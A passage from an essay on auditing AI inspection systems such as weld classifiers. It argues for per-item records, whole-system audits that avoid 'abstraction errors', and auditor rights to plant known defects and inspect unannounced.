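The first question answered "no" marks where the failure first appears. To answer the questions, the plant must keep the raw data, the processed image, the software version, the classifier's score and the reviewer's decision for every weld, including those it cleared. Medical device makers keep a design history file that documents how they developed a product, and Raji and colleagues propose one for algorithms. An inspection system needs a similar history for each item it inspects. The tennis authorities already ask for part of such a history when they audit the recorded time and position of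 every bounce.

Explaining the output still helps when the classifier is at fault. For instance, a map of the pixels that influenced the decision might show that a network trained on virtual flaws was recognising traces of the editing instead of the crack.

### A difference of degree?

Someone who audits AI systems could fairly object that these problems are not unique to physical inspection. Benchmarks contain wrong answers, people harmed by automated decisions stay silent, and developers tune their models to tests. On this view, the problems are more severe in inspection, but auditors who look at whole systems already know how to deal with them.

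This objection has a lot of support in the literature. Raji and colleagues ask for an overview of the whole engineering system and warn that decisions can each be correct in their own context but together cause a failure. Hawkins and colleagues start from the hazards of the complete system. They take account of automation bias, require a log of the faulty inputs the model may receive, and want operators to monitor assumptions such as good lighting.

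The central mistake is to examine one part of a system and treat the result as a verdict on the whole, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls an "abstraction error". One form is configuration drift, in which the model stays the same but its settings change, as happened when somebody switched off the tracking at Wimbledon. Another is an unsafe system assembled from safe components, such as an accurate classifier behind a misaligned probe.

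An auditor who followed this advice would ask most of the right questions, but the advice does not cover much of the physical work. AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, meaning the model and the computer it runs on. It takes the system's safety requirements as given, and the assurance case includes the explicit assumption that engineers have correctly derived the component's requirements from them. Hawkins and colleagues say that the safety case for the overall system must support this assumption. An argument that a plant's classifier is acceptable therefore does not, on its own, show that the plant's inspections are acceptable.

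*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes broader audits, but for developers of general-purpose AI. Auditors would examine a company's models, computing hardware and governance. The paper excludes the gradual loss of human skills from its scope. This is defensible for an audit of an AI developer, but skills matter a great deal when software replaces inspectors who may have to take over again.

The objection is weakest on access. Casper and colleagues describe four kinds of access, none of which includes permission to put a test object in front of a sensor. Access to a model cannot recover a crack that the sensor never recorded. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites, as a precedent for giving auditors secure access to models, but those inspectors can also measure the nuclear material itself. An auditor of an inspection system needs a comparable right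 to choose the items, place known defects among them and arrive unannounced. If the system's owner cannot grant this right, as with foreign missile bases, deeper access to the software does not make up for it.

Inspection engineers could in turn adopt two ideas from *Frontier AI Auditing*. It recommends that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they no longer do. It also describes what an audit at each level cannot detect. Under this approach, a nuclear qualification certificate would lapse if a new kind of crack appeared in service, and would list the flaw types that the trial left out.
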